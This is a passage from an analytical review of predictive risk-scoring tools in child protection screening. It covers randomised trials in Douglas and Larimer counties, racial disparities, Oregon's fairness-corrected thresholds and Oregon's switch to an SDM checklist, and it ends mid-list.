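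More recent evidence comes from a trial in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a risk score along with the usual records during child protection investigations. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

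These results weaken the case for withholding the score, but they don't settle the Douglas debate. The score went to supervisors, who did not visit the homes themselves. Both sides in Douglas would also have predicted the rise in placements, one because the score improves targeting and the other because it sways judgment. The fall in later reports favours the better-targeting explanation, although part of it could reflect more children living away from home.

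### A weaker warning for Black children

The Douglas model predicts removal about equally well across racial groups. Black children and other children with the same score had similar rates of removal, and so did Hispanic and non-Hispanic children. The model's performance is less even for the most serious harm. Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated how many times more likely children who scored 17 to 20 were to suffer a fatal or near-fatal incident than children who scored 16 or less. They used data from the whole Denver region and Larimer County, since Douglas alone has too few such cases.

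| Group | Relative risk at a score of 17–20 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All children | 3.9 | 2.64–5.76 |
| Black | 1.40 | 0.51–3.87 |
| Not Black, race recorded | 3.82 | 2.49–5.87 |
| Hispanic | 5.63 | 3.17–10.0 |
| Not Hispanic, ethnicity recorded | 1.52 | 0.82–2.82 |

A relative risk of 1 would mean that children with high scores were no more likely than other children to suffer severe harm. The interval for Black children includes 1, so these data do not establish any link between high scores and severe harm for them, but they do not rule out a strong one either.

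The developers call the differences between racial groups statistically insignificant because the intervals overlap. That test is too strict, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, if there were no real difference between Black and other children, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. If children with no recorded race count as not Black, the figure is about 4 percent. That difference is borderline, but the one between Hispanic and non-Hispanic children is clearer, because the intervals in the table do not overlap.

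One possible explanation is that agencies in the region removed Black children at lower levels of danger than other children. The model would then predict removals equally well for both groups but severe harm less well for Black children. The numbers are too small to confirm this.

The developers recommended telling call screeners that the link between score and severe harm varies by race. It is hard to see how a team could use that advice, because the model deliberately leaves race out, and a team that discounted a high score because the child was Black would be bringing race back into the decision. Douglas teams also get little practice with the problem, since only about 5 percent of the county's children are Black.

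*Colorado Trails* (2023), by the advocacy group National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, calls on the state to ban predictive algorithms throughout child welfare, which would include Douglas County's score. It also names Douglas as one of Colorado's two "child removal capitals", with a removal rate about 70 percent above the national average. That rate compares removals with the number of poor children, and Douglas has the lowest poverty rate in the state, so removals from families who are not poor can raise it a great deal. However, if the county does remove children too readily, a score that predicts removal is a poor guide to which children need protection.

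### The randomised trial

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman tested the tool in a randomised trial and published the results in the *Journal of Human Resources* in 2025. None of them had helped to build the tool. All three also worked on the study of the recorded meetings, which Eiermann and colleagues confirm were part of the Douglas trial. The county introduced the tool in February 2019 as a year-long trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' project page, *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

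Two or three teams met each morning. Under the trial plan, an administrator first used an online randomiser to pick which teams would have access to scores. Those teams opened the score after reaching a decision, and the others worked as usual. Staff logged when each meeting started and ended and what the team decided. In their abstract for *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), an American Economic Association conference session, the three researchers asked whether access to the score changed decisions to investigate, later reports, foster care placements and how long decisions took.

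The score had small effects on decisions. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with access to it were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. The researchers suspect that caseworkers fear missing a child in danger more than they fear making an unnecessary visit. On that reading, the score led the county to visit a few more of the high-risk families it had been turning away, but did less to reduce its visits to low-risk families.

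Grimon and Mills, who describe an earlier version of the study, also mention a small reduction in discussion time, which is surprising because opening a score at the end adds a step. Perhaps seeing a score that matched their view helped teams end the discussion. One caseworker in the recordings said that when the score supports a decision, "you're good".

The trial could not show whether children were any safer. Grimon and Mills attribute this to disruption from the pandemic and to the way the trial assigned families. It randomised by team and day, so a family reported again was assigned again. If half the teams had access to scores, there would be a seven in eight chance after three reports that at least one team had been able to see the family's score. Most reports concern families who have been reported before, so the group without scores shrinks over time and the effect of the scores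 becomes harder to detect. Staff also rotated between teams and may have applied what they learned from the scores on days when they couldn't see them. The Larimer trial avoided the problem of repeated assignment by keeping each family in the same group throughout.

In the recorded meetings, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between a report's score and the team's decision. Each extra point changed the odds of an investigation by only about 2 percent, well within chance. They take this as a sign that scores seldom changed anyone's mind. It also suggests that teams were still investigating high-scoring and low-scoring families at fairly similar rates, the pattern that had prompted the county to buy the tool. With so few reports, though, the analysis could easily miss a moderate link.

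The trial also did not test the effect of timing, because it compared a late score with no score rather than with an early one.

A study of another county found small effects at the other end of the risk scale. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large, unnamed western county where a technical quirk let teams see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families and had no effect on decisions about higher-risk ones. That reduction faded after the first months. The difference from Douglas suggests that local habits matter a good deal, and the fading is a reason not to rely too heavily on early results from any tool.

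### Whether Douglas still uses it

Douglas was still using the tool in spring 2024, when Allegheny County (2024) listed it among the places with such systems. There appears to be no later announcement that the county has dropped it, and no public confirmation that it remains in use in late 2026. The rules may also have changed. Eiermann and colleagues note that the county has updated the tool and its local procedures since the recordings, and that teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic. They link the 8 to 10 percent fall in the county's screen-in rate between 2020 and 2025 to the county's work on the over-reporting of families of colour, and do not attribute it to the score.

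## Larimer County's optional score and the trial that tested it

In Larimer County, researchers checked hospital records and found fewer injuries among children whose teams had access to scores. The Douglas trial could not show whether the score made children safer. Larimer also gave its teams more discretion than Douglas did. The software did not preset any decisions, and teams did not have to open the score.

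### In the meeting

A Larimer meeting began with someone reading out the hotline worker's full account of the call. Then one member, usually the supervisor, could type the report's number into the tool and read out each child's score. The team began deliberating only after this, and its decision had to be unanimous. One person went through the county's records on the family while another typed the main points into a shared document, usually including the scores.

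Besides closing a report, the team could send it down a high-risk track, which ends in a formal finding about the allegation, or a less intrusive low-risk track, which doesn't. It could also open a prevention case, pass the report to the police, or refer the family to voluntary services. The notes of one meeting record scores of 8, 2 and 1 for three children. The team thought the family had made good use of a crisis centre and that the allegation didn't meet the legal criteria, so it closed the report and suggested voluntary help with case management.

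Managers strongly encouraged teams to look at the score, but leadership did not monitor whether they did, and nobody faced consequences for not opening it. Before the trial, trainers worked through examples to make sure that no one would base a decision on the score alone.

Investigators had no access to the tool. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that an investigator could still have learned a score from the team's notes or by attending the meeting, but they had not heard of any investigator consulting a score before a visit.

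### Why the model leaves out the new allegation

The Larimer model uses several hundred facts about a household. Most of its predictive power comes from the family's past contact with the agency, including the allegations in earlier reports. The model doesn't use the allegation in the new report. The developers and their local partners agreed on the list of inputs. Grimon and Mills don't state the reason for leaving out the new allegation, but two of their examples suggest one.

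A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the child has no history. If a new call describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect, a long history doesn't justify investigating it. In both cases, the team can decide from the caller's report alone, which it has just heard read aloud.

Larimer's model leaves out the allegation, so the score covers the family's history and the team assesses the call. If the model included the allegation, a team looking at a score of 19 couldn't tell how much of it came from the call and how much from the family's past, and might count the same alarming detail twice. Leaving it out doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much compared with Allegheny's second version, though Larimer's model was trained on far more records.

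The drawback is that this kind of score doesn't fully correspond to the legal standard for screening. Haim and Vaithianathan note this problem in a very similar model they studied elsewhere.

### How the trial assigned families

The trial ran from 1 November 2020 to 29 March 2022. Grimon and Mills don't name the county, which they describe as one of the largest in Colorado, but Allegheny County DHS identified it as Larimer in its 2024 review of the research.

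When a family first came up for discussion, the software randomly assigned it to one of two groups. The tool showed scores for only one group. Teams could look up reports on families in the other group in the same way, but they saw no score and continued the discussion as usual. Staff knew about the trial and that some families would have no score.

Keeping families in the same group was hard because parents separate and households merge, so the researchers randomised mothers and gave each child the mother's group. A child stayed in that group if someone called about them again, which happened to 42 percent of the children during the trial.

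The county received 8,309 reports in those 17 months, but the analysis covers only 2,832 of them, concerning 4,681 children. It excludes later reports on the same children, families who had already appeared in a pilot, and reports that never went to an ordinary team. It also excludes the urgent and evening reports that had no score, so the results apply to routine team decisions, not emergencies.

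Teams recorded the score for at least 73 percent of the children who had one available. They probably used it more often than that, because some teams will have looked at the score without recording it. They recorded high and low scores about equally often.

### Fewer injuries and no more investigations

The researchers linked the children to inpatient and emergency room records from across Colorado to measure harm independently of the agency's decisions. They counted five kinds of hospital visit that may point to maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report to exclude check-ups that an investigation might prompt. The main analysis covers the 3,431 children reported in the first year of the trial.

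| Hospital visits per child | Average without access to scores | Change with access | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.21 | −0.06 | −0.107 to −0.013 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.66 | −0.10 | −0.21 to 0.01 |
| Avoidable emergency room visit | 0.168 | −0.020 | −0.063 to 0.023 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.020 | −0.007 | −0.016 to 0.002 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.013 | −0.001 | −0.010 to 0.007 |

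The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. All five kinds of visit became less frequent, but only the 29 percent fall in injuries is clearly distinguishable from chance, with a plausible range of about 6 to 51 percent. Grimon and Mills combined the five counts into a "harm index", which fell by 0.061 standard deviations. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.34 standard deviations higher than other children.

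There is little evidence that families began avoiding hospitals for fear of another report, which would have looked like a fall in harm. The total number of hospital visits did not change significantly, and neither did visits for cancer and Covid, which access to a score should not affect.

Teams with scores did not investigate more families overall, and the investigation rate stayed at about 30 percent. Removals and the length of discussions, which averaged 11 minutes, did not change significantly.

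Access to scores had its largest benefit among children with the worst values of the index, cutting their share from 1.6 percent to about 0.5 percent, or roughly 20 fewer children. The tool cost $250,000 to develop and $15,000 a year to maintain. Grimon and Mills estimated a lifetime benefit of $5 million, assuming that the tool prevented maltreatment of all 20 children. That assumption is generous because diagnosed maltreatment hardly changed, though such diagnoses are rare and a trial of this size could easily miss a difference.

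### How an optional number might have helped

Teams investigated high-scoring children at about the same rate whether or not they had access to the scores. In both cases, the investigation rate rose only modestly with the score.

Grimon and Mills think the score helped teams to judge everything else. They set this out in a simple model of how staff estimate risk. A child has a true risk r, which nobody can see. The team sees a noisy signal of it, m = r + ε, where ε is the error that comes from patchy records and hurried reading. A sensible team weighs this signal against the average risk of children in general, α:

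estimated risk = (1 − γ)α + γm, where γ = V(r) / (V(r) + V(ε))

V stands for variance, which measures how much a quantity varies from child to child. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the error shrinks. Suppose the average risk is 10 and the evidence about one child points to 4. The team's estimate is 7 if γ is 0.5, and 5.2 if γ is 0.8. If the score helps a team read a complicated history correctly, the team can rely more on what it knows about this child and less on the average.

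The trial offers some evidence for this. Children whose reports the team closed had a harm index 0.074 standard deviations lower when the team had access to scores, which suggests that these teams were better at identifying families who didn't need a visit. That estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual level. The evidence is firmer for the children the county investigated. Investigators found injuries on 6 percent of them when the team had no access to scores, and on about 11 percent when it did. The investigators hadn't been told the scores, so the most likely reason is that the teams had sent them to different children.

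The meeting notes offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Teams with access to the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills take this as a sign that the score freed teams from piecing together the past and let them concentrate on what had changed. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they chose the word lists from their theory after two automated searches of the notes had found no pattern.

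Almost all the benefit went to children with complicated reports, meaning those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital for something that might indicate maltreatment. For other children the estimated effect was close to zero. The score may have helped by saving workers effort when they had little to spare. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that workers would have thought about the family's history after seeing any number on the screen.

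Their account also depends on the investigations doing a lot of good, since sending investigators to riskier children prevents injuries only if the visits help. About 69 percent of the children in the hospital analysis had their reports closed without investigation, and those children were at lower risk when the team had access to scores. Random assignment made the two groups equally risky at the start, so the investigated children in the group with scores must have begun about 0.16 standard deviations worse off than those in the other group. Yet they seem to have ended up slightly better off. By this rough arithmetic, investigations would have had to reduce the index by about 0.2 standard deviations more than they did in the group without scores, which is over half the gap between children who entered foster care and the rest. That is a large effect for a visit and any services that follow.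 The margins of error are wide enough that the true figure could be much smaller, in which case the fall in injuries may be smaller too.

### How firm the result is

Grimon and Mills registered a plan before the trial and list their departures from it. The most important is that they later decided to use only children reported in the first year for the hospital analysis, though the plan had not specified a separate sample for it. This was reasonable because the hospital data stopped in June 2022, which left only three months of records for the last children to enter the trial. The county had also made scores available for every family on 30 March 2022, so the comparison group had scores from then on. When they include all 4,681 children, the fall in the harm index shrinks from 0.061 to 0.049 standard deviations and is significant only at the 10 percent level.

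The plan listed the hospital outcomes but not how to combine them. Most of the alternative indexes in the paper give similar results. One that records only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, gives nearly the same estimate, but it is no longer statistically significant. The result for injuries doesn't depend on any index, so it is more reliable than the combined result. But injuries are one of five outcomes, and a strict correction for testing all five would raise the p-value from about 0.01 to 0.06. The evidence favours a real reduction in injuries, but 29 percent is a very uncertain estimate of its size.

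The randomisation also had errors. Until March 2021 a coding error overwrote some families' group assignments, and the researchers dropped 238 children because of it. The attempted fix moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. It also assigned children without a recorded mother individually, which made large sets of siblings more likely to get scores. The researchers adjusted for the individual assignment and tested how much moving the 80 children could affect the results. Under the assumption least favourable to the tool, the fall in the harm index is 0.047 standard deviations and is no longer statistically significant.

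In the hospital analysis, the children whose teams had scores were, by chance, slightly less likely to have been to hospital before the trial, which could exaggerate the benefit. Adjusting for this and the other recorded differences barely changes the estimate.

Neither economist built the tool, but the trial was part of a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who develop such models. Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and the record of which group each family was in. The state's hospital association supplied the hospital records used for the main outcomes.

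The trial compared an optional score with no score, which is its biggest limitation for the question of discretion. Teams did not have to open the score or follow it. Grimon and Mills estimate that the harm index fell by 0.083 standard deviations for children whose teams looked at the score, but that is not an estimate of what would happen if a county required the remaining teams to look. Those teams may have skipped the score because the answer was already obvious or because they distrusted it. The paper also simulates a required cutoff, but the county did not try one.

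Although the score was optional, managers urged staff to use the tool, and the trial procedure asked teams to note either the score or its absence. A county that installed the software without taking these steps might see much less use. However, the benefits in Larimer showed no clear decline over the course of the trial, unlike the changes in screening that Haim and Vaithianathan found.

Hospital records also miss the harm done when a needless investigation badly frightens a family but sends no one to hospital. In the paper's model, overestimating a child's risk wastes the agency's time but doesn't harm the child.

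### What it found about Black children

Among children with scores in the lower half of the range, teams that couldn't see the scores were far more likely to investigate Black children than other children. The gap was 60 percentage points according to the paper's text and 43 in its main regression. It nearly disappeared when teams could see the scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score gave staff the confidence to close a report they might otherwise have investigated.

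Those huge differences rest on very few children. The sample included 170 Black children, or 3.6 percent, and some of the groups in the comparison may have had as few as 23. The agency had no record of race for another 29 percent of the sample. When the researchers filled some of these gaps from hospital records, the estimated reduction in the gap fell from 40 points to 22 and was no longer statistically significant. The result of the test they had registered in advance, which uses the full scale from 1 to 20, was not statistically significant either.

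The finding on health is weaker still. The harm index was higher for Black children than for others, and access to scores appears to have cut that gap by 61 percent, but the change is not significant (p = 0.55). The corresponding changes for Hispanic children, girls and low-income children are not significant either. Grimon and Mills rely on a joint test of all four, which gives a p-value below 0.001. If the four tests were independent, their combined p-value would be roughly 0.2, so the joint result depends heavily on how the four estimates are correlated.

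The Allegheny review, which used a 2022 version of the study, reports a 50 percent reduction in Larimer's racial gap in investigations and a 56 percent reduction in its gap in injury hospitalisations. In the 2025 paper, the halving of the overall gap in investigations is not statistically significant. The trial found no evidence that the optional score widened racial gaps. The score may have narrowed them, and a trial in a county with more Black families could test this properly.

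### Whether Larimer still uses it

The county kept the tool after the trial, and in April 2024 the Allegheny review listed Larimer among the places using such a system.

Larimer probably still has the tool, but later evidence is thin and the county does not appear to have confirmed this recently. A critical report by NCCPR (2025), the coalition that wants Colorado to ban these tools, refers to an algorithm in "two Colorado counties" without naming them in that passage. An undated advocacy handout, Safe and Stable Futures' *Recognize*, says that Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer have all put predictive models into use. The handout probably dates from around June 2026, when FREOPP (2026), a think tank, published a paper on predictive analytics with the same campaign's web address.

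There also appears to be no public account of the rules since the trial, so it isn't clear whether looking at the score is still voluntary. According to the handout, the three counties' models support assessments, in-home services and foster care oversight as well as hotline screening. The handout doesn't distinguish between the counties, but if this is true of Larimer, staff who deal with families after screening may now see scores that they couldn't see during the trial.

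## Oregon's compulsory score without a cutoff, and why the state dropped it

Oregon's screeners had to look at the score from the state's Safety at Screening Tool before deciding on a report, whereas Larimer's teams could leave theirs unopened. After looking, Oregon's screeners had as much discretion as Larimer's teams. No score triggered a default decision, and a screener could close a report even if it had the highest possible score. The tool covered the whole state, and Oregon is the only one of the four agencies to have announced that it was dropping its tool.

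### From 11 screeners to a statewide hotline

The Oregon Department of Human Services (DHS) modelled its tool on Allegheny County's and adapted it to Oregon's data and policies. It built the tool partly because investigations were increasing. Oregon's screeners assigned 43 percent of 67,466 reports for investigation in 2012 (about 29,000) and 51 percent of 85,974 in 2018 (about 44,000), according to a technical description that DHS published in November 2019.

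The department also thought screening could be more accurate, because it saw only a narrow gap in removals between assigned and closed reports. Within two years, 13 percent of assigned reports were followed by a child's removal, compared with 8 percent of closed ones. That inference is reasonable, but an investigation can also prevent a removal by bringing a family help, which would narrow the gap even if screeners chose well.

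Oregon DHS's mid-2019 *Safety at Screening Research Brief* describes the tool's rollout, which began in December 2018 with 11 trained screeners, some in a district south-west of Portland and some at the new central hotline. Only they had access until mid-February, and their experience shaped the training and procedures for everyone else. Meanwhile, the state was merging its district hotlines into the central one in Portland, finishing in April 2019. The new hotline hired about 70 percent of its staff from outside child welfare, so most screeners learned the job and the tool together. By July 2019, about 90 percent of screeners were trained and using the scores.

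The department expected that by December 2019 screeners would assign fewer low-scoring reports and more high-scoring ones, more investigations would find abuse, and fewer closed reports would lead to a later investigation or removal. It also hoped to reduce the overrepresentation of children of colour among those removed. But it warned that the tool's effects would be hard to separate from those of a new hotline and a largely new staff. Oregon ran no randomised trial like those in Colorado, and no published evaluation appears to show whether any of these changes occurred.

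### Two predictions on a scale of four

Each child received two scores. The "placement" score ranked the chance that the state would remove the child within two years if the screener assigned the report. The "assignment" score ranked the chance that the hotline would receive another report about the child within two years and send it for investigation if the screener closed the current one.

The department fitted the placement model to reports that screeners had assigned for investigation, and the assignment model to reports that they had closed. An investigation can change what happens to a child, so the records of investigated children are a poor guide to what happens without one. Separate models avoid mixing the two kinds of record, but the placement model, like Allegheny's, still used only records of investigated children, so it may do badly on the kinds of report that screeners nearly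 always closed.

Allegheny's first version used a similar pair of forecasts, and the county dropped the one for new reports partly because custody disputes lead to repeated calls. Oregon counted only later reports that the hotline chose to investigate, which should have filtered out some of those calls. But this meant the score partly predicted the screeners' own future decisions.

All the data came from OR-Kids, the state's child welfare database. The models used the type of allegation, the kind of person reporting it, the number and ages of the people involved, and the past reports, investigations and placements on file. The department counted 78 variables in December 2018 and more than 180 by November 2019. The models had no access to jail, health or benefits records, or to the screener's written account of the call.

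The models used only the previous 18 months of history. OR-Kids had started in August 2011, and the developers wanted every report in the training data to have the same length of history behind it. In the case of the hungry nine-year-old, the four earlier reports would have counted only if they fell within that period. A screener who found older ones in the file would have had a good reason to think the score too low. A family with no history still received scores, based on the new report alone, whereas Allegheny's tool produces none for such families.

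The software turned each probability into a score from 1 to 4. Scores of 1 and 2 meant the event was less likely than average, and scores of 3 and 4 meant it was more likely. When the department scored 144,166 children from past reports, 15 percent received a placement score of 1, 61 percent a 2, 21 percent a 3 and 3 percent a 4. To test the models fairly, the department never scored a child with a model trained on that child or on anyone else in the same report. Removal was far more common among children with a 4 than among those with a 1.

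Oregon gave each report the highest score of any child named in it, as in the three counties. Children already in foster care, who appeared in about 4 percent of reports, received no scores because other procedures applied to them.

### Opening the scores before deciding

Oregon DHS's *Research Update* (2018), a set of slides the department showed to state senators, describes what a screener had to do. In the boy's case, the screener would first retrieve the records of everyone named in the report, then enter their relationships, each person's role in the events, the type of reporter who had called, the county and at least one allegation. The screener would then click a button, and about nine seconds later a page would open with two scores for the boy, two for his sister and, in the lower left corner, the scores for the whole report.

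Before deciding, the screener had to tick a box labelled "I have reviewed the Probability Scores". The department told screeners to combine the scores with their professional discretion, and the published steps include no place to explain a decision that went against the scores.

Oregon also had no rule for weighing one score against the other. The boy might have received a 2 for placement and a 4 for assignment, meaning that removal was unlikely but another serious report was likely. The tool would have allowed one screener to send an investigator to avoid a worse call later, and another to close the report and hope that the school would find the family some help.

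The screener also had some influence over the scores. The models used the allegation type, so the choice between recording the boy's hunger as neglect and recording it as a "threat of harm" could have changed the result. The department knew that staff might adjust their entries to get the score they wanted, and it planned to check whether data entry patterns changed after it introduced the tool.

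The department's accounts of the tool mention no duty to consult a supervisor about a score, but one may have existed. When Oregon DHS rewrote its screening rules for the central hotline in 2019, it moved procedural details into a manual, where such a duty would probably have appeared. In a general guide to the reporting process, the department says the screener makes the decision "with supervisor support".

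The check on closed reports is better documented. The Oregon Administrative Rules (2024) require a supervisor to review every closed report within 10 days of the hotline receiving it. The rules in force in March 2024 did not require an equivalent review of every assigned report. The hotline was already tracking its performance against the 10-day limit in late 2019, but it often missed the limit. In the last three months of 2021, staff completed only 54 percent of closures on time, according to a quarterly report by the Oregon Child Abuse Hotline (2023).

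A screener who closed a report despite a score of 4 could therefore expect a supervisor to review the decision, perhaps weeks later, and probably faced more scrutiny than one who investigated a family with a score of 1. Douglas County's review plan had a similar imbalance. But Oregon supervisors reviewed all closures, and it is unclear whether they took the scores into account.

### Why four levels, and why after data entry

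The department worried about automation bias, its term for the unintended ways people change their behaviour when they work with a predictive tool. A screener might overestimate what the model could do, feel pressure to follow a score despite clear evidence against it, or ask the caller fewer questions, expecting the computer to supply the answer.

The short scale also addressed another worry, that screeners would set their own cutoffs. On a scale from 1 to 100, a screener might investigate girls who score above 40 but boys only if they score above 50, perhaps without noticing. That would introduce a new bias into the decision after the developers had tried to remove one from the model. A scale with only four levels has fewer possible cutoffs.

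This argument is only partly convincing, because a screener could still treat a 3 as enough for one family and not for another. The short scale also gave 61 percent of children the same placement score of 2, so the tool did little to help a screener choose between them. A tiny difference in probability could move a child from 2 to 3, while much larger differences within a level did not change the score. Allegheny and the Colorado counties accepted the opposite risk by using a 20-level scale.

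Screeners saw the scores only after they had gathered and entered the information, because the department wanted to avoid priming, where an early score influences the rest of the screening. The models couldn't have produced the usual scores much earlier anyway, because they required the allegation and the names as inputs.

Oregon screeners saw the score after finishing the interview but, unlike teams in Douglas County, did not have to reach a preliminary decision first. The score could therefore influence how they interpreted the facts, but not how they gathered them. This sequence also avoided a problem seen in Douglas, where teams that had already agreed on a decision rarely changed it.

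### Separate thresholds by race and ethnicity

Oregon's models used the child's race and ethnicity, which the Douglas model leaves out. The department argued that leaving them out would not remove bias, because other variables carry much of the same information. If Black children tend to have more past reports than other children, a model that counts past reports is partly using race. The department kept race and ethnicity in the models and corrected the results, a step it called the fairness correction.

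It first chose error rate balance as its definition of fairness, which compares how often the model is wrong about each group. A false positive is a child the model rates as high risk but the state does not remove, and a false negative is a child the model rates as low risk but the state removes. The published figures are consistent with a dividing line between low and high risk that falls between scores of 2 and 3.

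The department calculated both error rates for four groups of children. It then took every possible pair of groups and divided the lower rate by the higher one. Four groups make six pairs, and two kinds of error make 12 ratios. The error rate balance is the smallest of them:

error rate balance = smallest of the 12 values of (lower error rate ÷ higher error rate)

A value of 1 means that the model makes each kind of error equally often in all four groups, and a value near 0 means that at least two groups have very different rates of one kind of error. Before the correction, the placement model's value was 0.43 because of a gap in false positives. Among children whom the state did not remove, false positives affected 34 percent of Native American children and 15 percent of Black children.

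Next, a search program adjusted the thresholds, the probabilities at which a child moves from one score to the next, and could set different ones for each group. It was designed to bring the error rates closer together while keeping the predictions accurate and the thresholds near their original values. In an invented example, every child originally needs a 10 percent chance of removal to score a 3. The program might raise that to 13 percent for Native American children and lower it to 8 percent for Black children. A Native American child with an 11 percent chance would then drop to a 2, while a Black child with a 9 percent chance would rise to a 3.

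The correction raised the error rate balance from 0.43 to 0.76 and reduced accuracy from 81 to 79 percent. The table shows its effect on each group. The department labels the last group "WA", which appears to mean white and Asian children.

| Group | False negatives before | False negatives after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 36% | 29% | 15% | 21% |
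| Hispanic | 29% | 27% | 19% | 21% |
| Native American | 24% | 30% | 34% | 27% |
| White and Asian | 34% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| All children | 33% | 29% | 17% | 21% |

The correction mainly helped Native American families, who had faced far more false alarms than any other group. Afterward, they still faced about a third more than white and Asian families. For Black children, the corrected model missed fewer of those whom the state later removed, but it also gave high scores to more of those who stayed at home. Someone worried about needless investigations of Black families would not call that an improvement, although it follows directly from the department's definition of fairness.

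The small loss of accuracy is a poor measure of the correction's effect, because the state removed only about 7 percent of the children in the test. A model that rated every child as low risk would have been 93 percent accurate but would have missed every child who was removed. The error rates are more informative. Across all groups, the correction added a few thousand false alarms among the 144,166 children and avoided a few hundred misses.

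The correction also meant that the same score represented different levels of risk for children of different races. A Native American child needed a higher predicted probability than a Black child to score a 3, and the published display did not show screeners this difference. Douglas's developers reported that children with the same score had similar removal rates whatever their race, a property Oregon gave up. When removal rates differ between groups, an agency using an imperfect model generally has to choose between this property and equal error rates.

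The correction, like the model, used past removals as the right answers. It could address only the uneven errors that the model added, because equalizing error rates measured against biased decisions doesn't remove the bias in those decisions. The department nevertheless presented it as a way to address bias in its historical data.

The figures all come from old records, and little is known about the scores families received once the tool was in use. In the public records request *Oregon Safety at Screening aggregate data*, the journalist Feathers (2021) asked for average scores by race, gender and disability for each year. The published correspondence contains no such figures, but the department replied through a secure message system, so it may have sent something that never became public.

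### The decision to stop

Oregon began work on a replacement well before it announced that it would drop the tool. In 2020 it started working with Evident Change, the organisation behind Structured Decision Making (SDM), a family of checklists that workers fill in. By November 2021 it had a manual for the hotline, Oregon DHS's *SDM® Screening and Response Priority Assessment Policy and Procedures* (2021).

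In April 2022 the Associated Press published a story about Allegheny's tool, drawing on Carnegie Mellon University research which found that the tool had, in its early years, flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, then asked the state's department about racial bias. Wyden had raised concerns about its algorithms before and was a chief sponsor of a bill for national oversight of automated systems.

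On 19 May 2022 the department's deputy director, Lacey Andresen, told staff by email that hotline workers would stop using the algorithm at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022) reported the email for the Associated Press on 2 June, in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*. They reported that the department made the decision after "extensive analysis" and wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated.

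Wyden welcomed the news and said such decisions were too important to leave to "untested algorithms". He described the state as "pausing" the tool, but the department was replacing it.

The department's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, gave a more technical explanation, telling the Associated Press that the algorithm would "no longer be necessary" because it could not be used with the new screening process. In *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse*, a report by the Portland newspaper Willamette Week, Sunderland denied any connection with the recent media coverage and said that racially biased results were not the reason for dropping the tool. He said the department had decided in 2021 to replace its screening process to improve "equity, accuracy and consistency".

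These explanations are compatible, since a department can adopt a checklist because it expects fairer decisions and then find that it has no use for the score. The timing also supports Sunderland's explanation, because the checklist existed on paper five months before the Associated Press story. The hotline's manager, Kristen Khamnohack, gave similar reasons for the change in an undated newsletter, apparently from spring 2022. She wrote that screening should be as transparent and equitable as possible, and that 12 states had adopted an SDM screening tool or prepared to do so in the past five years.

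But Sunderland also told Ho and Burke that the state had decided only "recently" that SDM would replace the algorithm completely. The department may therefore have chosen the checklist in 2021 but not decided to drop the score until the spring of 2022, when it was facing questions from reporters and a senator. There is no direct evidence that these questions led to that decision.

Sunderland's technical argument is also weaker than it seems. Sunderland said that SDM uses information specific to the family, while the score was based on "aggregate child welfare data". The developers did fit the model to aggregate data, but each score depended on the details of one report and the history of the people named in it. It was technically possible for a screener to look at the score beside a checklist. The difficulty was probably one of policy, because the checklist's recommendation depends on whether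 the allegation meets the state's definition of abuse, which a probability of removal doesn't help to determine.

The department declined to explain further why it replaced the algorithm or to describe any disparities that had influenced the decision, and it does not appear to have published the "extensive analysis" mentioned in the email. This makes the stated aim hard to assess, particularly because the department had told state senators in December 2018 that it saw no significant bias in the decision to assign or close a report. Either the disparities grew after that, the department began measuring them differently, or it was concerned about a part of the process that the 2018 comparison did not cover.

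The public record doesn't show whether the score widened or narrowed disparities. Wider disparities despite the fairness correction would be important evidence against tools of this kind, but if the score narrowed them, the state may have given up something useful.

Other predictive projects in the department were also going badly. It had paused a pilot of a tool to help decide when foster children could return home, because the data were inadequate, and Sunderland did not expect the pilot to resume soon. It had considered but not built three more models: one to estimate the risk of death or severe injury, one to estimate whether a child should enter foster care, and one to suggest where to place the child.

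The department remained open to algorithms in general. Its research office, which had helped to develop the screening tool, argued in an autumn 2022 newsletter (Oregon DHS, 2022) that algorithms are just complicated decision-making processes, which can do good or harm depending on how people use them. The office also complained that the news media focus on errors.

Willamette Week reported that the checklist would replace the algorithm on 30 June 2022, but according to the hotline's later reports, the checklist was introduced in August. Screeners may have worked for a month or more with neither tool, or the algorithm may have stayed in use longer than the department had announced.

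### How the checklist divides the decision

The old tool required the screener to look at a score but left them free to decide within the law. Under the checklist, the screener still judges what the caller has described, and that judgment determines the recommendation.

Oregon DHS's *SDM® Screening and Response Time Assessment* (2024), the manual in use from February 2024, lists allegations under five headings: neglect, physical abuse, sexual abuse or exploitation, mental injury and threat of harm. The screener interviews the caller, reviews the family's history and ticks every allegation that fits its written definition. The recommendation is to assign the report if at least one allegation is ticked, and otherwise to close it.

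A screener can depart from the recommendation only for a reason on a short list. A report with a ticked allegation may still be closed in these cases:

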